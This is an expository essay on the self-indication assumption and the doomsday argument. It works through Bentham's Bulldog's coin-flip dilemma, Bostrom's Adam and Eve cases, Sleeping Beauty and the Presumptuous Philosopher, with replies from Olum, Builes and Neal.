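# Bentham's Bulldog on the Self-Indication Assumption and the Doomsday Argument

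## The doomsday argument and how the self-indication assumption cancels it

The doomsday argument uses probabilistic reasoning to conclude that humanity will probably end sooner than the ordinary evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids suggests. It starts from the fact that roughly 60 billion people have been born so far. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived it around 1980, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it at length. Most people who meet the argument think it is obviously false, but they disagree about why. One proposed answer is the self-indication assumption (SIA), the principle that your own existence is evidence that there are many people. If SIA is right, it exactly cancels the argument's shift towards an earlier end.

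Bentham's Bulldog is a blogger, also known as "omnizoid", who publishes in philosophy as Matthew Adelstein. His LessWrong post *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* presents the assumption as ordinary probability applied to one unusual piece of evidence. His paper *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, published in *Synthese* in 2024, argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and several stranger results. On Substack he has written at much greater length, using SIA to argue for God's existence. A later post there, *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*, restates the principle in a form meant not to depend on any theory of personal identity.

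### From birth rank to doom

A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability: a credence of 5% in rain means you think rain has a one-in-twenty chance. Bayes's rule says how credences should move when evidence arrives. For two rival hypotheses it is easiest to use in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis ÷ its probability on the second)

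Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, illustrates the rule with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You don't know which is which. You draw ball number 7 from the left urn. The chance of drawing it is one in ten if that urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million, so even odds become 100,000 to 1 in favour of the ten-ball urn.

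Carter and Leslie treat a person's birth rank, meaning their position in the order of all human births past and future, as if it were the number on the ball. Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) supplies the principle needed to apply the ball reasoning to people. It tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist at some time. The reference class is the set of observers from which you regard yourself as drawn. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) treat SSA purely as advice about credences and don't claim that any actual lottery took place.

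It is harder to say who belongs in the class. Bostrom pointed out in a 1996 paper that it can't include oak trees, since you could not have been an oak tree, and that it can't consist only of people born on or after the day you were born, since you would then come first in it no matter how long humanity lasted. For now, the class is all humans.

The physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, supposes that there are only two possibilities, a short future in which 200 billion humans are ever born and a long one in which 200 trillion are. The calculation also needs a starting credence in the short future, for which we can use 5%. According to Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, Leslie thought the ordinary dangers justified that probability for extinction within 200 years. This matches Olum's short future only loosely, because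 at roughly 130 million births a year the remaining 140 billion humans would take about a thousand years to be born, but any starting number will do.

A credence of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. On SSA, your chance of being the 60-billionth human is 1 in 200 billion if the future is short and 1 in 200 trillion if it is long. The first chance is a thousand times the second, so the odds become 1,000 to 19, and the probability of a short future rises from 5% to about 98%. Even someone who started with a credence of one in a thousand would end up at about 50%. The factor of a thousand is the same for any current rank below 200 billion, including Bostrom and Ćirković's figure of 70 billion and Bentham's Bulldog's figure of 110 billion.

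You can learn a lot from your rank even though every particular rank is improbable. Bayes's rule uses the ratio between the probabilities of your rank under the two hypotheses, and that ratio is a thousand for any of the first 200 billion ranks.

Another objection is that nobody learns their birth rank, since we all grew up knowing roughly what century it is. Leslie's answer, which Bostrom retells, is to imagine being in an isolation chamber without knowing your rank. Learning that your rank is above 200 billion would prove that the future is long. Learning that it is below 200 billion must therefore be at least slight evidence against a long future, or your credence in one could only go up. If someone who lost this information and regained it should lower their credence in a long future, so should someone who always had it but never thought about what it implied.

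The argument raises the estimate of risk without fixing where the estimate ends up. Leslie, who believes the argument, still gives humanity a 70% chance of colonizing the galaxy, Bostrom reports. The 98% above comes from one choice of starting credence and from allowing only two possible futures. (Richard Gott's independent version works with time instead of births. As Olum sets it out, a species about 200,000 years old has a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. What follows concerns the Carter–Leslie version.)

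### The cancellation

SIA adds an earlier step, in which your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain who, for all you know, might be you. Before you take your birth rank into account, you might be any human at all. The long future contains a thousand times as many humans as the short one, so the odds of the short future go from 1 to 19 to 1 to 19,000, and its probability falls to about 0.005%. Your birth rank then favours the short future by a factor of a thousand, as Carter and Leslie say, which returns the odds to 1 to 19.

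| Stage | Odds, short to long | Credence in the short future |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| SSA without SIA, after birth rank | 1,000 : 19 | about 98% |
| SIA, before birth rank | 1 : 19,000 | about 0.005% |
| SIA, after birth rank | 1 : 19 | 5% |

The result doesn't depend on the specific numbers. Let h be any hypothesis about how many humans there will ever be, N(h) the total if h is true, P(h) the ordinary estimate of h's probability, and r your birth rank. ∝ means "is proportional to", and at the end you scale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

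- Existing: P(h | I exist) ∝ N(h) × P(h)
- Birth rank: P(r | h, I exist) = 1 ÷ N(h), for any total of at least r
- Both together: P(h | r) ∝ [1 ÷ N(h)] × N(h) × P(h) = P(h)

N(h) cancels for every hypothesis, so the result is the same for a hundred possible population sizes as for Olum's two. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* runs the same calculation with 100 billion people against 100 quadrillion. The self-indication assumption favors the larger population by a factor of a million, and the doomsday argument favors the smaller one by the same factor, so the two cancel.

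The two adjustments cancel, so the original probability doesn't change. Someone who thinks that engineered pandemics make a short future 60% likely will still think so after making both. Olum concludes that the chance of the human race dying out quickly is just the chance you would compute from the various possible disasters. The 0.005% in the table includes only one of the adjustments, and a person who stopped there would be far too optimistic. In 1996, Bostrom warned against making only one adjustment, comparing it to stopping in the middle of a street when either pavement is safe.

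The cancellation also covers only the evidence from birth rank, so a believer in SIA may still have other reasons to revise the ordinary estimate. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA, combined with the absence of visible aliens, gives another reason for pessimism. Something seems to stop life from spreading through space. If that obstacle comes after creatures like us have appeared, the universe contains more of them, so SIA favours a late obstacle. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* accepts the direction of this inference. It replies that in an infinite universe the number of people like us would be the same wherever the obstacle fell, and that universes where many civilizations survive might contain vast simulations of early life. It calls these replies speculative.

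SSA can produce the same cancellation without SIA if the universe contains enough other observers. Suppose, as Bostrom does, that you know of a million civilizations with 200 billion members each and a million more with 200 trillion each, and that humanity is one of them, though you can't tell which kind. A random member of this population is a thousand times more likely to be human if humanity is one of the large civilizations. Learning that you are human therefore raises the odds of a long future by a factor of a thousand, learning your birth rank lowers them by the same factor, and the probability returns to 5%. The doomsday argument therefore has its full strength only if humans are more or less the only observers in the reference class. With SIA, the answer is 5% whether or not other observers exist.

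### Counting observers and counting candidates

Most of the literature repeats Bostrom's wording of SIA, on which you should, given your existence and other things equal, "favor hypotheses according to which many observers exist". In *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bentham's Bulldog instead says that SIA favors hypotheses with "more candidates for being your present self". A candidate is anyone who might be you, given everything you now know.

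*SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* illustrates the difference between counting observers and counting candidates with two equally probable hypotheses. On the first, ten people with red shirts and a hundred with blue shirts exist. On the second, only the ten with red shirts exist. You find yourself in red. If you count observers, the first hypothesis has 110 and the second has 10, so the first gains a factor of eleven. But only one person in eleven wears red on the first hypothesis, while everyone does on the second, so seeing your red shirt cancels that factor. If you count candidates, each hypothesis has ten people in red, so the odds stay even. SSA without SIA instead favours the second hypothesis by eleven to one, assuming that everyone belongs to your reference class.

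The two wordings of SIA therefore agree once you have used all your evidence, but Bostrom's is easier to misapply. On its own, it sounds like a general preference for universes with more beings, even beings you know you are not, and it gives the right answer only if you later remove the preference for those beings. Counting only candidates, the beings you might be, includes that correction from the start.

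It also shortens the reply to the doomsday argument to a single step. You know that you are about the 60-billionth human. The short and long futures each contain one person with that rank, so SIA favours neither and the 5% doesn't change. (No one knows their exact rank, but if you know it to within ten billion, both futures contain the same ten billion candidates.) The one-step route also has a small technical advantage, because it skips the intermediate probabilities that the two-step route needs. Those can't add up to one if the average number of people across all your hypotheses is infinite, so the two-step route breaks down in that case.

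*The Extremely Simple Explanation* goes a little further and states the principle in terms of centers, where a center is a particular person at a particular time in a particular possible world. It holds that the relative probability that you are one center or another doesn't depend on which other centers exist. In Olum's example, this means comparing "I am the 60-billionth human and the future is short" with "I am the 60-billionth human and the future is long", and ignoring the trillions of people who might come later. The odds are then just the ordinary estimate, 1 to 19.

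### Where the result came from

The cancellation is older than Bentham's Bulldog's work, and he doesn't claim to have discovered it. Bostrom and Ćirković trace the idea to a 1992 paper by the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks, who in their view presented it "not very transparently". The physicists Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page showed that the cancellation is exact in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994). The philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found the same thing independently. In *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999), they agree with Carter and Leslie that, given that we exist, our existing *now* favours an earlier end. But they argue that the fact that we exist at all favours a later one, and that in simple cases the two effects cancel. Dieks (2001) later described the doomsday argument as formally valid but ineffective, since it relates one set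 of probabilities to another without establishing what either should be.

Olum's contribution was to defend the assumption itself, with several arguments for it and answers to Bostrom's and Leslie's objections. In their reply, Bostrom and Ćirković agree that SIA, read as a boost proportional to the number of observers, removes the doomsday shift exactly. But they reject SIA, partly because it would let a philosopher settle a question in cosmology without doing the experiment, and they think its best feature is probably that it gets rid of the doomsday argument. Ćirković had already reviewed the arguments for the assumption in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* and found each of them either flawed or inconclusive.

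*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* tries to answer that criticism. Earlier defenders had shown that SIA is one way out of the doomsday argument, so a critic could still look for a less objectionable one. Bentham's Bulldog claims that SIA is the only way out.

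## The argument that every rival mispredicts a fair coin

Bentham's Bulldog defends that claim with a thought experiment about a coin that nobody has flipped yet. Suppose history begins with one person, who will at some point flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, she has no children, and nobody else ever lives. If it lands tails, she has 999 offspring. Everyone spends the first half of their life not knowing whether they are the first person, and then finds out.

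If you reject SIA, then in the first half of such a life you don't think the larger population makes tails any likelier, so you give heads and tails 50% each. (The flip may already be over for all you know, so these are the odds for how the coin lands whenever the first person flips it.) You know that on heads you must be the first person, and that on tails you have one chance in a thousand of being first. Then you learn that you are first. This is a thousand times more probable on heads, so by Bayes's rule the odds move from even to 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, even though you are the one who will flip the coin and you haven't flipped it yet.

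A believer in SIA doesn't have this problem, because she favoured tails by 1,000 to 1 before learning her rank, and learning that she is first brings her back to even odds. Anyone else has to accept odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads or find a reason to stay at even odds after learning that she is first. Bentham's Bulldog argues that both choices are absurd.

One might object to assigning you any chance of being first. Some philosophers hold that a person's origins are essential to them, so you could not have been born at any other time. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that the chance reflects what you know, regardless of what is metaphysically possible. If a poker player who thinks everything happens by necessity turns over ten royal flushes in a row, you should still suspect cheating.

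### Accepting the result

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, had already worked out what a believer in SSA must accept if the reference class contains all observers. In his Serpent's Advice, Adam and Eve know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which is so improbable that she almost certainly won't. Bostrom puts the ordinary chance of pregnancy at about one half and agrees that, given SSA, the serpent is right.

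In Lazy Adam, the couple have an infallible way of producing a child and resolve to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Bostrom suggests that the ordinary chance of a deer is one in ten thousand. If a child would bring the eventual population to two billion, the chance of being among the first two is one in a billion, so Adam should think it about 100,000 times likelier that the deer comes than that it doesn't. In a third case, Adam has already shuffled a pack of cards, and the couple resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top.

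Olum used the same pattern against the doomsday argument. He imagines a gambler who will spend her winnings on space colonies and asks whether she should therefore expect fair dice to fall against her. He also adapts one of Bostrom's cases. A nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone, and humanity commits to a huge programme of space settlement if the star explodes. Doomsday reasoning then implies that the supernova is improbable, even if the star exploded years ago and its light hasn't reached us yet.

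*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* adds a case called Future Graham's Number. A machine will guarantee humanity a future with more than Graham's number of people, unless the next 100 hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. The chance of that is about 1 in 10^581. But the chance of being among the first 110 billion people in so large a population is far smaller, so someone who reasons as Carter and Leslie do should expect the 100 royal flushes.

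Bostrom argues that Adam would be rational but mistaken. An outside observer who knew all the same facts, but wasn't a member of the reference class, would still put the chance of a deer appearing at one in ten thousand. Bostrom also holds that if Adam had tried the scheme, no deer would have come, because the nearest possible world in which he tries it has our laws of nature and the deer wherever they already were. Adam's resolution gives him evidence that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but doesn't cause one to come, so there is no psychokinesis. Adam is in a very unusual position, and any method of probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual positions. Bostrom compares him with prisoners in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside. If every prisoner bets that his own cell is blue, ten will lose even though they followed a good rule.

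Bentham's Bulldog replies that the objection is to Adam's credence, not to the possibility that he turns out to be wrong. A theory that told people who feel lucky to be 90% confident of heads would be bad because 90% is the wrong credence, however the coin landed. I think this is right, and the comparison with the prisoners makes the problem clearer. Ninety of the prisoners gain by following the rule, but the coin case has no such lucky majority. Only a first person can ever use the odds of 1,000 to 1, since anyone born later knows that the coin landed tails, and a first person's coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Bostrom himself admits that the overall effect of everyone adopting SSA is harder to judge in the Adam and Eve cases than in the prison.

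Ćirković proposed a different defence in 2004. We don't expect time travellers to kill their own grandfathers, because something must always get in the way, and he suggests treating Adam's scheme the same way. Adam should expect that he won't carry it out, or that some other mishap will keep his descendants few, so he needn't expect a deer to appear. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, reasons similarly about a future world government that tries to ward off gamma-ray bursts by promising to multiply the population if they occur. Carrying out the plan would lead either to a series of wild coincidences or to our being among the very first of an astronomical number of people. SSA makes both extremely improbable, so we should think it just as improbable that the situation ever arises. But he doubts that realistic numbers remove the strangeness, though they make the shifts in probability smaller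 and harder to notice.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* gives four replies to Ćirković, and I find the first the most convincing. Suppose a bomb will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, and the world is otherwise safe. The doomsday reasoner has no likelier disaster to expect, so she must expect 47. With Olum's totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people, her credence in 47 rises from 2% to about 95%. The second reply is that we can imagine people who justifiably believe they are in such a situation. The third is that we can ask what follows from a belief even if nobody could rationally hold it. The fourth is that Ćirković's own conclusion is odd, because it implies that Adam firmly intends to have a child but expects not to, purely because the child would have many descendants.

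### Refusing to update

The other choice is to give heads a 50% chance both before and after you learn that you are first. This breaks conditionalization, the rule that when you learn something, your new credence should equal your old credence given that thing. Your old credence in heads, given that you were first, was 1,000 in 1,001.

It also means expecting your own credence to rise, which Bentham's Bulldog calls the probabilistic version of "heads I win, tails we're even." Before you learn your rank, you give tails 50%. You have a 49.95% chance of learning that you are a later person, which would make you certain of tails. Otherwise you will learn that you are first and stay at 50%. On average, you expect to end up about 75% confident of tails. If you expect that, you should already be more confident of tails now.

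People defend this position mostly in discussions of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. Thirders say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be one third, which is what SIA gives if you count awakenings as it counts people. Halfers say it should be one half. The researchers could tell Beauty on Monday that it is Monday, and toss the coin that night. The philosopher David Lewis held that learning the day should raise her credence in heads from one half to two thirds, which is the first choice in the coin case. Double halfers keep it at one half, which is the second.

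Bentham's Bulldog attacks halfers with a version in which Beauty wakes infinitely many times unless a poker game at the end of the first day produces ten royal flushes in a row. On waking, she thinks the royal flushes almost impossible. Then she learns that it is the first day. If she is going to wake infinitely often, the chance that it is the first day is zero, so she becomes certain of ten royal flushes in a game that hasn't started. The argument doesn't need infinitely many awakenings, which raise a separate problem because equal probabilities for infinitely many days can't add up to one. Ten royal flushes have a chance of about 1 in 10^58, so 10^70 awakenings would be enough to make Beauty confident of them. But the argument only works against halfers who update as Lewis did, because a double halfer doesn't change her credence in the royal flushes when she learns that it is the first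 day.

In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* (2020), the philosopher David Builes gives double halfing a principled basis. He starts from the view that what you should believe now depends on your present state of mind, without regard to your earlier beliefs or to which past and future people are you. He then measures the inaccuracy of a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. If Beauty's credence in heads is h, she might want to minimize one of two quantities:

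- Expected total over her awakenings: ½(1 − h)² + ½(2h²), which is lowest at h = 1/3
- Expected average over her awakenings: ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest at h = 1/2

Builes argues for using average inaccuracy. He imagines that on tails the Tuesday waker is a newly created duplicate of Beauty. If Beauty cares about her own total inaccuracy, her answer changes from one third to one half because the second waker is somebody else, but on his starting view, facts about identity shouldn't matter. A thirder could also ignore identity, by adding up the inaccuracy of everyone who might be Beauty. Builes would answer that she should care only about the accuracy of her present belief. The resulting rule is to base your credences about the world only on your evidence about the world, not on your evidence about where you are in it. If you learn "I am the first person", you learn nothing new about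 the world, since you already knew there was a first person.

This weakens the complaint about conditionalization, because Builes rejects rules that tie your credences to your earlier ones. Bentham's Bulldog gives another case, which concerns a single moment. One person exists and flips a coin at the end of the day. If it lands tails, a second person comes into existence and flips another coin at the end of the second day. This second coin has no effect on anything. You are alive and don't know which person you are. How likely is it that the coin you will flip today lands heads?

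| Possibility | Without SIA | With SIA |
|---|---|---|
| You are first and your coin lands heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| You are first and your coin lands tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| You are second and your coin lands heads | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| You are second and your coin lands tails | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Your coin lands heads | 5/8 | 1/2 |

Without SIA, the first coin still has a 50% chance of landing heads, in which case you are certain to be the person flipping it. The other 50% is split equally between your being first and your being second. So before you flip a fair coin, you should be 62.5% confident that it will land heads. Both kinds of halfer face this result, since they agree about what to think before anyone learns whether they are first or second.

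Builes could point out that "the coin I will flip today" refers to different coins depending on who you are, and that his rule still gives a probability of one half for heads when the coin is described as "the first coin". That is true, but it doesn't help much when someone offers you a bet on the coin in your hand. Over many runs of the experiment, about half of all the coins people flip land heads.

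### Whether only SIA escapes

Bostrom and Ćirković claim to reject both SIA and the doomsday argument. They say SSA gives the right probabilities only in special cases, because it accounts for which observer you are but ignores which moment of your life is the present one. Bostrom's book replaces observers with "observer-moments", brief segments of an observer's life, and lets the reference class change with what you know.

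His example is a coin that on heads produces a black-bearded man and a white-bearded man, and on tails only a black-bearded one. Each man created spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. In the dark, he should give heads a 50% chance. With a single reference class, a man who sees that his beard is black should lower that to one third. But Bostrom allows a separate reference class for the moments when a man knows his beard is black. Everyone in that class sees a black beard whichever way the coin landed, so seeing one is no evidence about the coin, and the chance of heads stays at 50%. Similarly, the person who learns that she is first joins a class of only people who know they are first, and she still gives heads and tails even odds.

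Bostrom defends the second choice by saying that conditionalization applies only if you gain information without losing any. The man who sees his beard loses something he knew before, that he was at that moment ignorant of its colour. But this kind of loss happens whenever anyone learns anything. Someone who opens a letter also stops being ignorant of what it says, and she still has to update on the contents. Bostrom mostly argues that changing the reference class is permissible, and asks what could show that people in different states of knowledge must use the same one.

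*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* answers with an Adam who doesn't know that he is Adam or that no one else exists yet. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the first human has enough to bring the total to 10 billion. Then a voice tells him that he is the first human, which is evidence of 10 billion to one against his having descendants. If God will give him a wife and billions of offspring unless 20 coins all land heads, he should bet on 20 heads at over 9,000 to 1 in favor, even though the odds against 20 heads are about a million to one. Leaving future people out of the reference class doesn't help him, because before the voice spoke, he might have been one of them for all he knew.

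The case works well against someone who simply says that future people don't count. It is weaker against Bostrom, because he would say that Adam's reference class changed when the voice spoke. The dispute then returns to whether Adam may ignore evidence that one hypothesis guaranteed and the other made extremely improbable.

The statistician Radford Neal found a separate problem with narrow reference classes. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he gives Sleeping Beauty a companion, a Prince whom the researchers wake on both days however the coin lands. If the Prince wakes and finds Beauty awake too, he should assign heads a probability of one third, because she was certain to be awake if the coin landed tails but only 50% likely to be if it landed heads. Beauty has exactly the same information, and they can talk. If her reference class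 contains only her own awakenings, she says one half, and neither can give a reason for the disagreement. If both use a class containing everyone's awakenings, SSA gives about one third, the same answer as SIA. Other civilizations affect the doomsday argument in the same way. The coin dilemma therefore has its full force only if nobody exists outside the experiment.

Neal rejects both SSA and SIA, which seems to offer another way out. He proposes conditioning on the fact that someone with all your memories exists, but not on the fact that this person is you. In the coin case, let ε be the tiny chance that any given person has exactly your memories. Before you learn your rank, the chance that such a person exists is ε on heads and 1 − (1 − ε)^1000, or nearly 1,000ε, on tails. So you favour tails by about 1,000 to 1. Once your memories include being told that you are first, only the first person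 could have them, so the chance is the same either way and you return to even odds.

These numbers match SIA's, but Neal's rule doesn't need a reference class to reach them. The two give different answers only where exact duplicates of you are likely. If all thousand people had identical memories until they learned their ranks, someone with those memories would be certain to exist whether the coin landed heads or tails, so Neal's rule would give 50% both before and after they learned their ranks, as double halfing does. Neal regards such cases as too fantastic to trust, and notes that even Beauty's two awakenings would differ in details such as which way a fly crawls up the wall. He estimates that the universe would have to be larger than its visible part by a factor of 10 to the power of about 30 billion before another person was likely to share your memories. I would therefore count his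 proposal as SIA in effect for ordinary cases, and as the second choice for the rest.

### Whether the future can count as evidence

Both halves of the dilemma rely on the premise that if you know an event's objective chance, and whether it happens will affect only the future, then your credence in it should equal that chance. Bentham's Bulldog defends this premise on the grounds that a past event can explain evidence you already have, as Caesar's crossing the Rubicon explains the historical record, whereas an event that hasn't happened can't.

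SIA also leads to credences that differ from the chances. Before learning her rank, a believer in SIA gives tails odds of 1,000 to 1, though for all she knows the coin hasn't been flipped yet. This violates the premise only if the premise covers people who don't know whether the consequences have already happened or are still to come. Bentham's Bulldog applies it once they know.

Bostrom argues that a defender of SSA need not grant this. David Lewis's Principal Principle tells you to match your credence to the known chance unless you have "inadmissible" information, and Bostrom argues that your own birth rank is inadmissible. In his example, Quantum Joe is alone in the universe and builds a device with a one-in-ten chance of printing a zero. Any other digit will set off a machine that makes ten thousand clones of him. SSA makes Joe about 99.9% confident of a zero. Bostrom thinks Joe can accept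 that the chance is 10% and still hold this credence, because chances summarize objective facts and don't cover which person you are. Ćirković had made a related point in 2001, that the critics confuse the objective chance of the deer appearing with the credence a particular observer should have. Bentham's Bulldog replies that his intuition was always about the credence.

Bostrom's reply is consistent, so a defender of SSA can reject the premise without contradiction. But birth rank would be a strange kind of inadmissible information, because Joe's rank doesn't depend on what the device prints. The usual example of inadmissible information is a reliable report from the future, which is evidence about the outcome because the outcome helped to produce it.

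In one of Olum's thought experiments, an experimenter puts people in rooms 1 to 10, and the person in room 10 calls a coin toss. If he calls it wrongly, she fills another 990 rooms. When she picks everyone at random from a large pool, you learn nothing about the toss from finding yourself in the first ten rooms. For this to be evidence about the toss in the way the doomsday argument requires, she would have to guarantee you a place and give you an equal chance of being in each room she ends up using. She can do that only if she knows before filling the first ten rooms whether he will call the toss correctly, which is impossible if the coin is truly indeterministic.

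Leslie is willing to accept results like Joe's. Bostrom defended them in a paper where he also called them "deeply counterintuitive", and a year later he proposed the shifting reference classes to avoid them.

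## Whether to accept the Presumptuous Philosopher's verdict

SIA also leads to confidence that looks unearned, and its critics usually point to Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher case. In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. T1 implies a finite universe with a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a much larger but still finite one with a trillion trillion trillion. The theoretical considerations favour neither. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will rule out one of the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely.

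The philosopher has applied SIA correctly. If T2 is true, there are 10^12 times as many observers who might be you, so even odds become a trillion to one in T2's favor. In the doomsday argument, your birth rank cancels this boost. It can't do so here because, as Bostrom and Ćirković point out, you would need your rank among all observers, not just humans, and you don't know how many observers elsewhere came before you. They regard the case as close to a reductio of SIA.

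In *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (2002), the philosopher Bradley Monton tries to keep SIA and still side with the physicists. He argues that you can get the doomsday shift without knowing your birth rank, as long as you know you have a property that equally many people would have on either hypothesis. His example is being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, during one particular minute of April 2002. If there are a trillion times as many observers, a random one is a trillion times less likely to be that person, which cancels the boost from SIA.

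This works for hypotheses about humanity's future, because the same people are in Kentucky now under each of them. It is doubtful for T1 and T2, because a universe with a trillion times as many planets is more likely to contain one with a Kentucky on it, which restores the missing factor. Bostrom and Ćirković also disagree with Monton but say they lack the space to explain why.

Monton's reasoning does hold in a variant from *A Stranger Priority* (Carlsmith 2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis that defends SIA. On both theories, Earth sits at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and everyone who lives elsewhere can tell that they aren't at the centre. The sphere is bigger on T2, but you couldn't be any of the extra observers, so SIA favours neither theory. The philosopher, like everyone else, needs the experiment to decide between them.

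### Olum's prior against large universes

Olum accepts the philosopher's verdict, as long as the two theories start out about equally likely. He imagines a single agreed theory on which universes of both sizes exist. Almost all observers would then live in the large ones, so an observer should be nearly certain that their own universe is large. Olum treats possible observers the same way as actual ones, so he gives the same answer when only one of the two kinds of universe exists.

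He also accepts a related consequence that Leslie had used against SIA. The astrophysicist L. S. Marochnik suggested that planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose he had said so before anyone knew where the Sun was, and the Sun then turned out to be at about that distance. Leslie thinks this would be important support for the theory. With SIA, if the theory and a rival on which planets are everywhere start out equally probable, they also end up equally probable, because both put the same number of people where we are. Olum admits that this is quite counterintuitive.

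A believer in SIA also needs a way to resist crank theories. Olum imagines a crank who is convinced that each planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks this is garbage, but the chance that they are all wrong is surely more than 1 in 10^(10^100), and SIA would then make the theory very likely. To avoid this, the believer's starting credence in the theory has to be below 1 in 10^(10^100).

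Olum argues that we already have credences like that. If a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today and you refuse, you presumably think the chance that he will pay is below 10%. If he raises the offer to $10 million and you still refuse, you must think the chance is below one in 10 million. So your credence that he will pay has to fall at least as fast as the offer grows. Olum suggests that credence in a cosmological theory should perhaps likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. T2 would then start out a trillion times less likely than T1, and SIA would only raise it to even odds.

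Ćirković replied that he would happily hand over the dollar if the stranger gave no other sign of dishonesty. He thinks a slot machine with an unknown mechanism is a fairer comparison, because lying isn't a concern and a $1 million jackpot is a better reason to play than a $10 one.

Bostrom and Ćirković object to Olum's prior, which gives larger universes a lower probability. They argue that Occam's razor counts against independent assumptions, free parameters and ad hoc clauses, but not against large amounts of space or large numbers of electrons. Cosmologists don't mark theories down for size, and most of them probably think the cosmos is infinite. The prior also contradicts the case, which stipulates that the physicists find T1 and T2 about equally credible. Monton makes this last objection too.

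This doesn't answer the crank, and neither does a general preference for simple theories, because 10^(10^100) takes only a few symbols to write. A believer in SIA therefore needs some penalty for extravagant populations. But T2 has as much support from physics as T1, so a penalty for theories with nothing else in their favour would not change the philosopher's trillion-to-one odds.

### The losing bet

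Bostrom and Ćirković then devised a second case, to which Olum's prior doesn't apply because the two theories, T3 and T4, agree about the size of the universe. Ćirković had already tried comparing theories by the density of observers, but his denser theory implied at least 10^15 observers in every inhabited planetary system, which he thought wildly implausible. In the joint version, observers are a trillion times denser on T4 than on T3, but both densities are so low that we shouldn't expect to see another civilization. The universe is so vast that it almost certainly contains many quintillions of them on either theory.

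The philosopher, still alive in 2200, again calls the experiment unnecessary. The physicists offer a bet in which they pay $1,000 if the result favours T4 and the philosopher pays $10,000 if it favours T3. The philosopher accepts, and the result favours T3. Because there is a one-in-a-million chance that the experiment was misleading, the physicists propose to repeat it. The philosopher still gives T3 only one chance in a million and takes the same bet again.

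The numbers are right, but the philosopher still responds to evidence. The first result cuts the odds in favor of T4 from a trillion to one to a million to one. A second, independent result of the same strength would make the odds even, and a third would make T3 a million times likelier than T4. Carlsmith adds that it is a little unfair to have the philosopher lose, because if SIA is right, the first loss was about a one-in-a-million event. He compares it to a story in which someone bets heavily against Bob winning the lottery and loses twice in a row.

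Suppose a fair coin settled whether T3 or T4 is true, and every civilization had a philosopher who took the bet. Over many such universes, every philosopher would lose in half of them, but those universes would contain only about one in a trillion of all the philosophers, so nearly everyone who followed the rule would make money. The first person in the coin case can't appeal to a similar majority of winners. Critics of SIA can answer that there may be only one universe, and that a rule with an even chance of ruining everybody in it is a bad rule. The bet therefore illustrates the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

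Bostrom and Ćirković reject the attempt to rescue Olum's idea by penalizing theories for their number of observers instead of their size. They reply that this penalty is just as unjustified and would cancel SIA altogether. In Olum's own doomsday example, the penalty would multiply the odds of a short future by a thousand, SIA would divide them by a thousand, and birth rank would multiply them by a thousand again, bringing the probability of a short future back to 98%.

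### Existence as evidence about the past

Bentham's Bulldog accepts the verdict without any special prior, and says he doesn't find it particularly counterintuitive. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* considers a harder case, in which a finite universe would become infinite only if the players in a poker game a hundred years ago got many royal flushes. SIA implies that they did. He compares this to inferring that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, since you already have the evidence of your own existence, which would be very unlikely if the players hadn't got the royal flushes.

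SIA doesn't support the same inference about a poker game tomorrow. If the royal flushes would create people only later, you already know that you aren't one of those people, so your credence stays equal to the chance. Bentham's Bulldog credits this point to Carlsmith, who thinks near-certainty about how a fair coin will land before anyone has flipped it is a worse result than near-certainty about cosmology.

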